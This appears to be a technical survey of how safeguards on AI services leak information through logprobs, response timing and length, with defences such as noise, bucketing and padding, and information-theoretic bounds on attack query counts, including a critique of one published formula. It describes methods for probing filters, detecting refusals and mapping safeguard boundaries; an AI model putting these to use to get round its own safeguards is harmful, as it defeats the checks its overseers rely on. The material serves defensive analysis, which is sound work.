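| Add noise | Average repeated responses | Reliability of each single score |

Of these measures, only withholding the probabilities removes the extra signal entirely. Returning only the top few does not reduce the signal from a filter with two labels, since either probability can be calculated from the other.

The effect of rounding depends on what the operator rounds. If the interface rounds probabilities to the nearest percentage point, anything below 0.5% appears as zero, so an attacker who starts at 1 in 10,000 sees no progress until the probability has risen fiftyfold. Rounding the logprob to a whole number hides much less, because −9 still places the probability between about 1 in 13,000 and 1 in 5,000. Adding fresh noise before rounding partly defeats the purpose, because repeated queries can then return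 values on both sides of a step, and the proportion on each side shows how close the true value is to the step.

Hughes and colleagues added Laplace noise to the filter's logits to test it as a defence against membership inference. At scales up to 0.1, the attack's success fell by 2 to 5 points and the filter lost less than 1 point of accuracy. At a scale of 0.5, it fell from 87% to 70% for the smallest model.

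These results appear to describe an attacker who gets one noisy response per conversation. At a scale of 0.5, the noise in the difference between the two logits has a standard deviation of 1.0. An attacker who repeats the query 100 times and averages the differences reduces this to 0.1. That is the same as for a single response at a scale of 0.05, where the defence achieved a reduction of at most 5 points. If the operator fixes the noise for each text with a keyed hash, the attacker can average over near-copies of the text instead.

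### Noise and distortion against attackers who adapt

Researchers have compared noise with other ways of altering scores mainly on image classifiers. In these tests, the attacker makes small changes to a picture and uses the returned scores to decide which to keep. Javeri and colleagues tested several defences against Square Attack, which changes randomly chosen square patches and was limited to 1,000 queries per picture. The table's last column gives the average total change to the returned probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 2, for a different set of photographs.

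| Defence | Successful attacks | Change to scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 0 |
| Fresh noise on the picture | 80.5% | 0.11 |
| Fresh noise on the logits | 64.1% | 0.26 |
| Random scaling of the logits | 47.3% | 0.33 |
| Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a fixed distortion | 43.4% | 0.28 |
| Gradient confusion, a fixed distortion | 30.7% | 0.58 |

Javeri and colleagues propose gradient confusion, which keeps the classifier's top label but alters the other information in the scores so that they point the attacker in a wrong direction. The method adds no randomness, so averaging can't remove the distortion. Its extra computation increases the time per query by about 15%.

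They also tested adaptive attacks on a different classifier. Averaging ten responses succeeded 36.2% of the time against random scaling and 24.0% against gradient confusion. An attack that reverses direction when it stops making progress succeeded 30.1% of the time against gradient confusion. But the ordinary Square Attack reached 33.8% against the same classifier in the main experiments, so these adaptive attacks don't establish a worst case. Averaging may waste queries on a defence that gives the same response every time.

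The distortion also seems to slow attackers more than it stops them. Javeri and colleagues followed ten pictures over 100 steps and found that the direction implied by the scores was, on average, 25 to 28 degrees away from the true one. A small step 28 degrees off still makes 88% as much progress as a perfect one, so allowing more queries would probably raise the success rate.

Attackers can also learn the pattern of a fixed distortion. AAA alters the scores so that, over certain ranges, a change that helps the attacker looks like a setback. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) showed that an attacker can get past it by switching direction whenever progress stalls. This lowered one classifier's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5% with one version of AAA, and from 79.9% to 17.5% with another.

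Their own defence changes the reported margin, the gap between the top two scores. It divides the possible margins into intervals and each interval into narrow strips. The reported margin rises with the true one in every second strip and falls as the true one rises in the others, so an attacker can't reliably tell from the reported margin whether the true one is growing or shrinking. Across four attack tactics with 2,500 queries each, the same classifier's accuracy never fell below 66.3% with this defence. With the stronger of two levels of noise added to the picture instead, the lowest accuracy was 53.8%, and the noise also made the classifier mislabel 4.3% of the pictures when there was no attack.

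Fu and colleagues' formula suggests that an attacker can tell which kind of strip a reported margin came from, although they argue otherwise. Margins from rising strips always end up in the upper part of an interval and margins from falling strips in the lower part, so anyone who knows the length of the intervals and the point that separates the two parts can calculate the true margin exactly. The defence depends on keeping those two numbers secret, and none of the four tactics included an attempt to work them out. Fu and colleagues also tested a version that picks between rising and falling at random for each query. It performed about as well, but they consider it easier to bypass.

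Neither defence changes the top label, so neither affects attackers who use only decisions. The percentages don't carry over to text filters, where an attacker has to change whole words or characters instead of adjusting pixels slightly.

### What honest users lose

Many people who ask for logprobs want to know how far to trust an answer. A developer in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* describes using them as a confidence signal for classification labels. A company that sorts customer messages this way could send those with uncertain labels to a person. Without logprobs, it would need to classify the same message about 100 times to estimate a label probability of 80% to within 4 percentage points.

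Researchers need the same numbers to study calibration, such as whether a model is right 80% of the time when it assigns a probability of 80%. Distorted scores are useless for this even if every label is correct. With gradient confusion's average change of 0.58, a classifier that is 90% confident could appear only 61% confident.

Logprobs also help safety auditors. A thousand clean attempts can't rule out a p of 1 in 10,000, but with logprobs an auditor might find a harmful opening with that probability within a few queries. The auditor would still have to check whether a harmful answer follows. Finlayson and colleagues point out that customers could use logprobs to detect when a provider has changed a model without telling them.

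Visible reasoning also helps with oversight. A developer can see why a model refused a legitimate request, and someone supervising an autonomous model can notice a harmful plan before the model carries it out. An operator that hides the reasoning from senders can still monitor it internally, but outside researchers then have to rely on the operator's account or on summaries that may leave out important details.

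A reasonable compromise is to give the public only decisions and answers, and to give approved researchers and auditors the scores and reasoning through logged accounts with query limits. The limits should apply even to trusted users, because an attacker who stole one of their accounts would get these stronger signals too.

The operator should set access to logprobs by account or by model rather than by request. Withholding them only for requests near a sensitive policy area would reveal the boundary, just as withholding decisions near it does.

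## What response time and length reveal

Response time and length depend on the safeguard's actions, so they can reveal what it did even when the operator withholds scores and reasoning and words every refusal the same way.

### How a safeguard changes the timing

Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, point out that a language model takes roughly the same time to write each token. The total response time is therefore about

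T ≈ T₀ + n T₁

where n is the number of tokens in the response, T₁ is the time per token, and T₀ covers everything before the first token, including the input filter. With T₀ = 0.5 seconds and T₁ = 20 milliseconds, a 500-token answer takes 10.5 seconds and a 30-token refusal takes 1.1 seconds. If the input filter stops the request, the model writes nothing and the refusal can arrive in under half a second.

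*DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), a study of chatbot moderation around elections, describes output filters that stop an answer while it is being generated. The point where the text breaks off shows roughly which passage triggered the filter.

Response times can differ even among requests that pass. According to *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), safety classifiers with 7 to 9 billion parameters take 50 to 90 milliseconds on one common graphics card. In the two-stage pipeline of Cunningham and colleagues, only about 10% of traffic reaches the second classifier. If answers have to wait for that classifier, a slight delay shows the sender that the first classifier gave the request a high score, and therefore that the request was close to the boundary even though it passed.

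Timing can also undo deliberate randomness. Suppose a filter gives its real decision with probability t and otherwise refuses at random. If the random refusals skip the classifier, they come back sooner, and a sender who can measure the difference can discard them and keep the real decisions. The operator can prevent this by running the classifier every time and making the random draw afterwards. Storing decisions for reuse also leaks information, because looking up a refusal is faster than computing one. A quick refusal shows that someone has sent the same request before, and that may have been another user if all accounts share the stored decisions.

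### The sender and the eavesdropper

Someone probing a safeguard chooses the request, reads the response and can repeat both as often as the query budget allows. Timing mainly helps them work out which component acted. An eavesdropper on someone else's connection sees only the sizes and arrival times of encrypted packets, and normally observes each exchange once. The eavesdropper wants to learn something about the user, such as what they asked about or whether the service refused.

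Most published evidence concerns eavesdroppers and shows that response time and length carry information about the text. The main studies didn't test ways to locate a filter's boundary, so their success rates are weak evidence of how fast a sender could map a safeguard.

A uniform refusal message makes it harder for the sender to tell which component refused, but it also gives every refusal the same length, which can help someone watching network traffic recognise refusals. Encryption doesn't hide that length because, as *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) explains, the encrypted data is as long as the original plus a small constant. Unless the operator pads the message, anyone with an account can trigger it, note its size and look for that size in other people's traffic.

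### Timing a filter from outside

The most direct evidence comes from image generators. Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025), in *Exposing the Guardrails*, timed refusals by OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. For DALL·E 2, they compared 25 words that it always refused with altered versions that it also refused. They alternated between them so that changes in server load would affect both, and took the median time for each. DALL·E 2 refused every original word within 0.25 seconds and took longer to refuse every altered version. Villa and colleagues concluded that a simple list of banned words stopped the originals and a slower filter stopped the altered versions.

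DALL·E 3 has a language model rewrite each request before it makes the image. Most refusals arrived within 5 seconds, but a small group arrived at about 12.5 seconds, slightly later than most finished images. This suggests that a second filter checks the image. Villa and colleagues also saw DALL·E 3 refuse a request and accept the same request at another time, which they attribute to random sampling in the rewriting step. An auditor can use response time to tell whether an intermittent refusal happened before or after the image was made.

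In image generators, the stages take seconds, so a few timings are enough to tell them apart. The timing differences are much smaller with text filters. In *Behind the Refusal*, Hackett and Garraghan (2026) combined timing with wording and the technical details of the web response to distinguish filter blocks from the model's own refusals. Their method reached an average F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, of 98% on new prompts. The result doesn't show how well timing alone would work if an operator made the other two signals uniform.

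An attacker can also use processing time to search for inputs that a classifier gets wrong. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, describes an attack that used only processing time, which varied with the number of active units in the neural network.

Senders can sometimes get a server's response time without network noise. In a Stanford project on prompt caching, Gu could read the server's own timing in the responses of more than half of the interfaces tested, often from undocumented header fields. An operator should remove such fields before considering any other defence against timing attacks.

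### Reading encrypted conversations

When a service streams its answer one token per packet, the size of each packet reveals how many characters the token has. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained a language model to turn these lengths back into sentences. Many sentences fit the same lengths. Even if only one four-letter noun and one five-letter noun are unknown, there are nearly 800,000 possibilities. The model can narrow these down because assistants write in a predictable style and each reconstructed sentence helps with the next. The attack accurately reconstructed 27% of responses and identified the topic of 53%. Affected services included those from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. Cloudflare, a network company that also runs AI services, noted that the attack works only if the service streams its answers and the attacker has access to the traffic.

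Packet timing can reveal a conversation's topic even when packet sizes are hidden. To save time, many services use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all at once. When the large model accepts the drafted tokens, several arrive in quick succession, so predictable text arrives faster than difficult text. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo answered easy requests, such as counting to 100, twice as fast as hard ones. On open models that used speculative decoding or similar methods, they could tell medical from programming conversations 89.5% to 99.8% of the time after ten messages.

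The attack's accuracy on commercial services depended on the task. With GPT-3.5, an eavesdropper could tell with 94.7% accuracy which of two known requests a user had sent. On the ChatGPT website, an eavesdropper using both timing and packet sizes could identify the topic of a single message about 80% of the time, and which of ten languages it was in about half the time. The attack on GPT-3.5 suddenly stopped working after about a month, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. An eavesdropper therefore has to keep collecting new examples.

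Even if a service sends the whole answer at once, an eavesdropper can use the response time to estimate roughly how many tokens the model wrote. Zhang and colleagues used output length to infer which label a model chose when it classified a text and explained its choice, since explanations for one label tend to be longer than for another. They identified GPT-4o's label correctly 86.9% of the time from the exact token count when the examples in the prompt exaggerated the difference in length, and 74.7% of the time from response times measured over the internet. A refusal might be easier to detect because it resembles a label with an especially short explanation, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test refusals.

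McDonald and Bar Or ran the largest of these tests. They asked 28 models whether money laundering is legal, wording the question 100 ways and repeating each version 100 times, and mixed these with 11,716 questions on other subjects. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering questions from packet sizes and timing. Their main measure was precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic) averaged over all levels of recall (the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags). Guessing would score about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models.

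Sizes revealed more about the topic than timing did. For Mistral Large, sizes alone gave 100%, while timing alone gave at most 64%. Timing alone never exceeded 86% for any model. Raising GPT-4o's temperature from 0 to 1 made no statistically significant difference, so the randomness in sampled answers doesn't seem to hide the topic.

The study also projects that, for 17 models, an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the money-laundering conversations without a false alarm, even if there were 10,000 other conversations for each one. But the projection is based on few test cases. For other models, precision falls abruptly to 2.3% at 10% recall, which is what one false alarm among about 2,300 ordinary questions would produce. A classifier with no false alarms in 2,300 questions could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 0.13%, at 95% confidence. At 20% recall and the same 10,000-to-1 ratio,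 that rate would produce about 65 false alarms for every money-laundering conversation found. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the projection conservatively.

After the 2024 study, Cloudflare began adding a string of random length to each streamed token. McDonald and Bar Or notified providers from June 2025, and OpenAI and xAI responded with fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft also used random-length padding. Other providers declined or never replied. All the attack results predate these fixes, except for one test of Microsoft's padding, which lowered the score for GPT-4o mini from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think the padding probably makes the attack impractical for now.

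*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes a program that runs on the same machine as a language model and uses the load on shared memory to infer how long each response takes. From these times, it distinguished refusals from answers with a balanced accuracy of 95.5% for a small Qwen model and 65% to 82% for a larger one, where guessing gives 50%. It failed on Mistral 7B because that model responds to forbidden requests at full length instead of refusing briefly.

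### Why random delay helps so little

Suppose two filters refuse with the same words, but one takes 50 milliseconds longer than the other, and each filter's response times have a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds. A sender who times one refusal can identify the filter correctly only 55% of the time. Averaging about 350 timings reduces the error rate to 1%.

The operator could add a random delay with a standard deviation of 400 milliseconds. Independent variations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total becomes

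√(200² + 400²) ≈ 447 milliseconds

and the sender now needs about 1,700 timings. If the delay is equally likely to take any value from zero to its maximum, that maximum has to be about 1.4 seconds, and users wait an extra 0.7 seconds on average. Forcing the sender to collect 100,000 timings would take an average delay of nearly six seconds.

These figures also assume that the sender averages the timings, which isn't always the best method. Real delays often include a few very slow responses. One filter tested in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) had a median delay of 41 milliseconds, but one request in 100 took more than 326. The median is then a better guide than the average, because a few extreme values barely affect it. If a header reports the server's own time, and that time varies by only 50 milliseconds, a sender needs about 22 timings when there is no added delay.

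### Releasing responses at fixed times

Bucketing, which holds each response until the next of a few fixed times, works better. Köpf and Dürmuth developed it against timing attacks on cryptography. Suppose the two refusals in the example are ready after 0.45 and 0.5 seconds on average, and the whole spread of 200 milliseconds arises on the server. If the operator releases refusals only at one second, two seconds and so on after the request, nearly all go out at one second, whichever filter acted. The sender can tell the filters apart only by how often refusals miss the one-second release, which is 0.3% of the time with the faster filter and 0.6% with the slower one.

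| When the refusal goes out | Average extra wait | Correct guesses from one timing | Timings for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As soon as it is ready | None | 55% | 350 |
| After a random delay of up to 1.4 seconds | 0.7 seconds | 52% | 1,700 |
| At whole seconds | 0.5 seconds | 50.2% | 9,000 |
| At multiples of 1.5 seconds | 1.0 seconds | 50.0% | 80 million |

The last figure assumes bell-shaped noise. Real servers have more slow responses than a bell curve predicts, so the true number would be much lower, but the operator can measure how often each filter misses the slot. *Isonomy* (2026), which deals with leaks through shared caches, uses a similar test, under which a defence is secure if the two distributions of release times are so close that one timing gives an attacker hardly any advantage.

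Bucketing also limits leakage when the operator doesn't know what a sender is looking for. As with decisions, a response released in one of m time slots reveals at most log₂ m bits. A sender who repeats one request k times learns only how many responses fell into each slot. Two slots allow k + 1 possible counts, so 1,000 repeats leak at most log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits. A sender who varies the request can learn up to one bit each time, so the slots should be wide enough that nearly all refusals fall into the same one.

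Predictive mitigation, proposed by Askarov, Zhang and Myers, adjusts the schedule instead of fixing it in advance. The system predicts when each response will be ready and releases it at that time. If a response misses its time, the system moves to a slower schedule. If the wait starts at one second and doubles after every miss, up to 64 seconds, there can be only six misses, and an observer learns only the schedule and when the misses happened. Over 10,000 responses, the timing of the misses reveals at most 6 log₂ 10,001, or about 80 bits, compared with up to 10,000 bits for two fixed slots. But a few slow requests can leave everyone with a long wait, so the operator would need a separate schedule for each account and a rule for speeding up again. Each return to a faster schedule allows further leakage.

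### What it costs to hide length

Bucketing is easiest to apply to a response sent all at once. A streamed answer needs a schedule for every token. Carlini and Nasr propose sending packets at a constant rate, with an empty packet whenever no token is ready. At one packet every 10 milliseconds, users notice almost no delay, but traffic grows by 50% to 300%. At one every 80 milliseconds, traffic grows by less than 10%, and each token arrives 4 to 13 milliseconds later. The packets must also be the same size. This preserves streaming and hides the timing of individual tokens, but an eavesdropper can still see when the stream ends.

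Partial measures leave more information exposed. McDonald and Bar Or found that grouping tokens in fives removed most of the risk for most of the models they tried, but GPT-4o mini was unusually hard to protect. On that model, grouping lowered their attack's score from 98.2% to 94.8%. Inserting fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

The operator can also hide the length by padding every response to one of a few sizes. With sizes of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, the length reveals at most 1.6 bits, whereas an exact count up to 4,096 can reveal 12. A 300-token answer then uses as much traffic as a 1,024-token one, and its stream has to stay open for as long. If the operator holds the response until it is complete instead of streaming it, the reader of a 500-token answer waits about ten seconds for the first word.

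How much of this is worth doing depends on the observer. The sender reads the response anyway, so the operator doesn't need to make a refusal look like an answer. It is enough to release all complete refusals at the same time after the request, for example at two seconds, and let answers stream as usual. *Mirage* (2026) similarly delays fast responses to cached prompts so that they look like slow ones, without repeating the computation. Releasing refusals at a fixed time delays people whose requests the service refuses, including those it refuses by mistake. A stream that an output filter cuts off is still recognisable, and an allowed request may still take longer if it went through an extra check. The operator can hide the extra check by starting all answers at a fixed time after the request, which delays everyone slightly.

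An eavesdropper, by contrast, must not be able to tell a refusal from an answer. The operator therefore has to pad refusals to the size of ordinary answers and take as long to send them. The extra data and delay are hard to justify for a general chatbot, but easier to justify for a service whose users could face arrest if someone watching the network learned that they had asked a forbidden question.

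## Turning leakage into a number of queries

Rounding a score, padding a response or releasing refusals on a schedule lowers the leakage per query. To set a query limit, an operator needs to know how many queries an attack would then take. The averaging rule gives that number only for attackers who average. Two results from information theory give a lower bound on the number of queries any attacker needs to reach a chosen error probability δ, whatever the method. A third formula, published in 2025 for attacks on language models, fails on yes-or-no questions, although it looks simpler and more general.

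### Kullback–Leibler divergence

Suppose an attacker has to decide between two cases, such as "filter A refused this" and "filter B refused this". In the first case response x arrives with probability P(x), and in the second with probability Q(x). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Seeing x multiplies the odds in favour of the first case by P(x)/Q(x). The logarithm turns these multiplications into additions, so D is the average evidence that one response adds when the first case is true. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

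Suppose a flag reports a hidden yes-or-no fact correctly 60% of the time, with fresh randomness for each query. Each "yes" report multiplies the odds that the fact is "yes" by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each "no" report divides them by 1.5. If the fact is "yes", a report adds ln 1.5 = 0.405 to the log-odds with probability 0.6 and subtracts it with probability 0.4, so D, the average change per report, is 0.2 × 0.405 = 0.081 nats.

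The divergence D can depend on which case is true. If a request gets through 1% of the time and the alternative is that it never does, D is infinite, because a single success rules out the alternative. If the request never gets through and the alternative is that it does 1% of the time, D is ln(1/0.99), or 0.010 nats, because each refusal is only slightly more likely than it would be under the alternative.

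The total divergence over k independent responses is kD. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the total for adaptive attackers as the sum of each response's expected divergence, given everything before it. This total is at most k times the largest divergence that any single query can produce.

### Telling two cases apart

Any rule for choosing between two cases has one error probability when the first is true and another when the second is true. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, these two probabilities sum to at least ½ exp(−D), where D is the total divergence. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applies this inequality to human ratings of models.

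The proof is short. The best rule picks the more likely case for each possible record of responses, so its two error probabilities add up to the overlap between P and Q, which is Σ min(P, Q). Two standard inequalities (Cauchy–Schwarz, then Jensen) give

Σ min(P, Q) ≥ ½ (Σ √(PQ))² ≥ ½ exp(−D)

If both cases are equally likely beforehand, the overall error δ is half the sum. With k queries of divergence D each, this means δ ≥ ¼ exp(−kD), or

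k ≥ ln(1/(4δ)) / D

For the 60% flag and δ = 1%, k is at least 3.22/0.081, so the attacker needs at least 40 queries. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) improves the constant ½ to about 0.69, which raises the minimum to 44.

The inequality holds for the divergence in either direction, so an auditor can use the smaller one. With δ = 1%, an attacker needs at least 321 queries to distinguish the request that gets through 1% of the time from the one that never does. The obvious rule, answering "never" if no attempt succeeds, requires 390.

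For bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ and averages that differ by d, D is d²/(2σ²). In the earlier timing example, a filter added 20 milliseconds to response times that had a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, and averaging took about 1,100 queries to reach an error of 5%. Here D is 0.005 nats, so under that noise any analysis of the timings needs at least 322 queries to reach the same error.

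### Finding one value among many

Fano's inequality covers secrets with many possible values, such as a threshold or key. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) calls it the oldest tool for proving such limits and arguably still the most versatile. Suppose the secret has K equally likely values and each query leaks at most I bits.

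1. Before any query, the uncertainty is log₂ K bits.

2. After k queries, at least log₂ K − kI bits remain. This follows from the chain rule, which splits the total information into what each response adds to the earlier ones.

3. If the attacker's best guess is wrong with probability δ, the remaining uncertainty can't be large. Someone could complete the attacker's knowledge by saying whether the guess is right, which takes h(δ) bits on average, and, if it is wrong, which of the other K − 1 values is correct, which takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits. Here h(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ.

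4. The uncertainty left in step 2 therefore can't exceed h(δ) + δ log₂(K − 1), which gives

k ≥ (log₂ K − h(δ) − δ log₂(K − 1)) / I

For a threshold with 1,024 possible positions and δ = 5%, the numerator is 9.2 bits. If the filter reverses 40% of its decisions at random, each decision leaks at most 0.029 bits, and the minimum number of queries rises from 10 to 318.

For a yes-or-no fact, K is 2 and the bound becomes (1 − h(δ))/I. The 60% flag leaks 0.029 bits per report and h(1%) is 0.081, so k is at least 0.919/0.029, or 32. Textbooks often use a shorter form, which Scarlett and Cevher also give:

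δ ≥ 1 − (kI + 1)/log₂ K

With K = 2, the right-hand side is −kI, so the short form allows any error. Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2023), in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, keep the exact entropy term and solve for the error numerically to bound how well an attacker can reconstruct private training data from a model.

The chain rule needs care when queries are repeated or adaptive. Adding up the leakage from a hundred reports of the 60% flag gives 2.9 bits, but the fact contains only one bit. Scarlett and Cevher explain that if the responses are independent once the secret is fixed, their total leakage is at most the sum of their individual leakages. This upper bound is enough for a lower bound on k.

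For an adaptive attacker, I must be the most that any query could leak, whatever the attacker already knows. For example, asking whether a secret is one particular value out of 100 leaks 0.08 bits at the start. Once the attacker has narrowed the secret down to two values, asking about either one leaks one bit. For a yes-or-no response, an auditor with no better figure can always use I = 1.

For a single yes-or-no fact, Fano's bound never rises above 1/I however small δ becomes, which means 35 queries for the 60% flag. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound keeps growing as δ shrinks, and for the same flag it reaches 154 queries at an error of one in a million. Fano's bound is better for large secrets because it grows with the number of bits the attacker has to learn.

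### The chance of one right guess

Both I and D are averages, and an average can hide a rare but serious leak. Suppose a secret has 1,024 equally likely values. One mechanism reveals the whole secret in 1% of its responses and nothing in the rest. Another rules out 6.7% of the values in every response. Both leak an average of 0.1 bits per response. But one response from the first mechanism makes the attacker's best guess 11 times as likely to be right, on average, while one from the second makes it only 1.07 times as likely.

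Min-entropy leakage measures this difference. It is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which a response raises the average chance that the attacker's best single guess is right. By this measure, the first mechanism leaks 3.5 bits and the second leaks 0.1. The 60% flag raises the chance from 50% to 60%, so it leaks 0.26 bits.

Guo and colleagues use a related measure, the attacker's advantage, which is the improvement over the best blind guess divided by the largest possible improvement. The 60% flag gives an advantage of 20%. These measures suit a secret that one lucky guess would compromise, such as a key, but they don't replace I in Fano's inequality.

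### A single formula for every attack

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, proposed a simpler rule for attacks on language models. The attacker wants to infer a target property T, for example whether the model will comply with a harmful request. Each response leaks I bits about T. They claim that every attacker, adaptive or not, needs at least

k ≥ log₂(1/δ) / I

queries to reach an error probability of δ, whatever kind of property T is and however likely its values are beforehand. An operator could then estimate I for each signal the interface returns and set a query limit below k. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from the university where both researchers work, presents the formula as a ruler for comparing attacks.

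A flag that is always right refutes the claim. It leaks one bit and settles a yes-or-no question in one query, but the formula gives a minimum of 6.6 queries for an error of 1%. The formula also ignores blind guessing. An attacker who tosses a coin reaches an error of 50% without any queries, but the formula gives a minimum of 35 queries with the 60% flag.

The table compares the formula with the valid bounds and with two methods that an attacker could use. All figures are for an error of at most 1%.

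| Calculation | Flag that is always right | Flag that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Fano's inequality (lower bound) | 1 | 32 |
| Bretagnolle–Huber (lower bound) | No minimum | 40 |
| Stopping early (method) | 1 | 59 on average |
| Majority vote (method) | 1 | 133 |
| log₂(1/δ)/I (claimed lower bound) | 7 | 229 |

With the 60% flag, a majority vote over 131 reports is wrong slightly more than 1% of the time, so the attacker needs 133 to get below 1%. An attacker who can stop at any point can instead wait until one answer leads the other by 12 reports, which takes 59 queries on average and is wrong 0.8% of the time.

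An operator who trusted the formula might allow 200 queries per account, but an attacker could learn the fact in 133. A limit of 39 would be safe for this purpose, because the Bretagnolle–Huber bound rules out reaching an error of 1% with fewer than 40 queries. Whether a limit between 40 and 132 is safe depends on whether the attacker can stop early and how lucky they are.

### Where the proof goes wrong

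The first mistake is in the use of Fano's inequality. For a yes-or-no fact with equally likely values, the inequality gives kI ≥ 1 − h(δ). Kaneko and Baldwin then note that h(δ) is less than log₂(1/δ), which is true for any δ below ½, and conclude that kI ≥ log₂(1/δ). But putting a larger number in place of h(δ) gives only kI > 1 − log₂(1/δ). For δ = 1%, this bound is kI > −5.6, which is always true.

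The second mistake is in their argument that an attacker can match the formula. They analyse a sequential test, which adds up the evidence from each response and stops when the total crosses a threshold, like waiting for a lead of 12. The speed of this test depends on the KL divergence, D, between the two cases. They equate I with the average of the two divergences, D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P), and state that I and D differ by a factor of at most 2. For the 60% flag, D is 0.117 bits and I is 0.029 bits, so they differ by a factor of 4. For the flag that is always right, I is one bit and D is infinite.

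The correct formula compares each case with the mixture M = ½(P + Q):

I = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

It follows that D is at least 2I when the two cases are equally likely. When δ is small, the sequential test therefore needs, on average, at most about half of log₂(1/δ)/I queries, apart from a constant. So for yes-or-no facts, the formula gives roughly a sufficient number of queries for a competent attacker, although Kaneko and Baldwin presented it as the minimum for even the best attacker.

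The formula holds for large secrets but is too weak to be useful for them. Kaneko and Baldwin derive it for K equally likely values from the short form of Fano's inequality, assuming that (1 − δ) log₂ K − 1 is at least log₂(1/δ). For δ = 1%, this is true from K = 211 upwards. But the short form gives a better bound, which grows with the size of the secret. For a secret of 1,000 bits, the short form shows that the attacker has to collect at least 989 bits, whereas the simplified formula gives a minimum of 6.6.

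For continuous quantities, the paper fixes the precision the attacker wants and lets δ shrink. The valid bound then approaches a constant and doesn't contain the log₂(1/δ) that the paper reports. An appendix recovers the log₂(1/δ) by requiring more precision as δ falls, but this is a different problem.

Their definition of leakage can also underestimate what an adaptive attacker learns, because it takes the largest I over all requests but not over everything the attacker might already know. Suppose one request reveals which of 16 codes is valid, and any request with the valid code returns a 1,000-bit secret. At the start, a request with a guessed code leaks about 63 bits on average, because it usually fails. Two queries should therefore leak no more than 126 bits, but an attacker who first asks for the code gets all 1,000 bits with the second query.

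The abstract also claims that a modest increase in disclosure changes the number of queries an attack needs from "quadratic to logarithmic", while the introduction gives the change as 1/δ to log(1/δ). Neither follows from the formula, which has no sudden transition because halving I doubles k at every level of leakage.

The version published at NeurIPS contains the same errors. Kaneko and Baldwin removed the preprint's assumption that signals and targets are independent across queries. For secrets with many or continuous values, they instead assume that the signals are independent once the target is fixed. They still treat the total information as exactly k times I, which is false for the hundred reports from the 60% flag.

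Other researchers have started to rely on the formula. *Spore* (2026) describes an attack that extracts private information from language models. It plots the logarithm of the error against the number of queries and interprets the slope as bits leaked per query. It notes that a query about a yes-or-no fact can reveal at most one bit, but reports a slope between 1 and 1.5 for GPT-5.4.

Such a slope doesn't measure leakage. If a flag is right 99% of the time, the error rate is 1% with one report and 0.03% with a majority vote of three. The slope over the two extra queries is 2.5 "bits" per query, although each report leaks only 0.92 bits.

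### What the experiments measured

Besides their proof, Kaneko and Baldwin tested attacks on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. The attacker tried to get a harmful answer, extract the hidden instructions that an operator gives a model, or recover articles that the model had been trained to forget. The attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with the model's reasoning, the answer with log-probabilities, or all three.

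According to the abstract, attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only answers, about a hundred with log-probabilities and a few dozen with the full reasoning. Two of the attack methods were adaptive and used these signals to choose the next query. A third reworded the request without using the responses.

For each setting, Kaneko and Baldwin estimated I and plotted the number of queries against it, both on logarithmic scales. If doubling the leakage halves the number of queries, the points lie on a line with slope −1. Across the seven models, the average slopes ranged from −1.03 to −0.97 for the adaptive attacks and from −0.32 to 0.26 for the non-adaptive attacks.

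These slopes don't confirm the formula. Fano's inequality and the Bretagnolle–Huber bound for the 60% flag would also give slopes near −1 as the flag's reliability varied, because k is roughly proportional to 1/I in both. The formula differs from them in its factor log₂(1/δ), and none of the reported comparisons varies δ.

The statistics contain a minor error. According to the text, none of the adaptive slopes differed significantly from −1, and every p-value (the chance of a deviation at least this large if the true slope were −1) was above 0.05. But the table lists 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. This is the smallest p-value across that model's tasks, and with as many as 21 tests in all, about one result below 0.05 would be expected by chance.

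#### How they estimated the leakage

The estimates of I are a bigger problem. Kaneko and Baldwin trained a neural network to predict success from the signals, computed three estimates that are designed to fall at or below the true mutual information, and kept the largest. An estimate of I that is too low overstates the number of queries required, so the choice they call conservative is the opposite for an operator. If the true leakage is twice the estimate, a limit based on the estimate allows twice as many queries as it should.

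It is also unclear what the extra signals could have added in the harmful-answer task, where an attempt counted as successful if a moderation classifier flagged the response. The text of the answer alone determined success, so neither the log-probabilities nor the reasoning could add information about it. Yet Kaneko and Baldwin report that revealing either one raised the leakage by about 0.5 bits per query. Most likely, their network recognised success more easily with the extra signals. In the other two tasks, success depended on how closely the answer matched a hidden text, so extra signals could in principle have helped an observer who didn't have that text.

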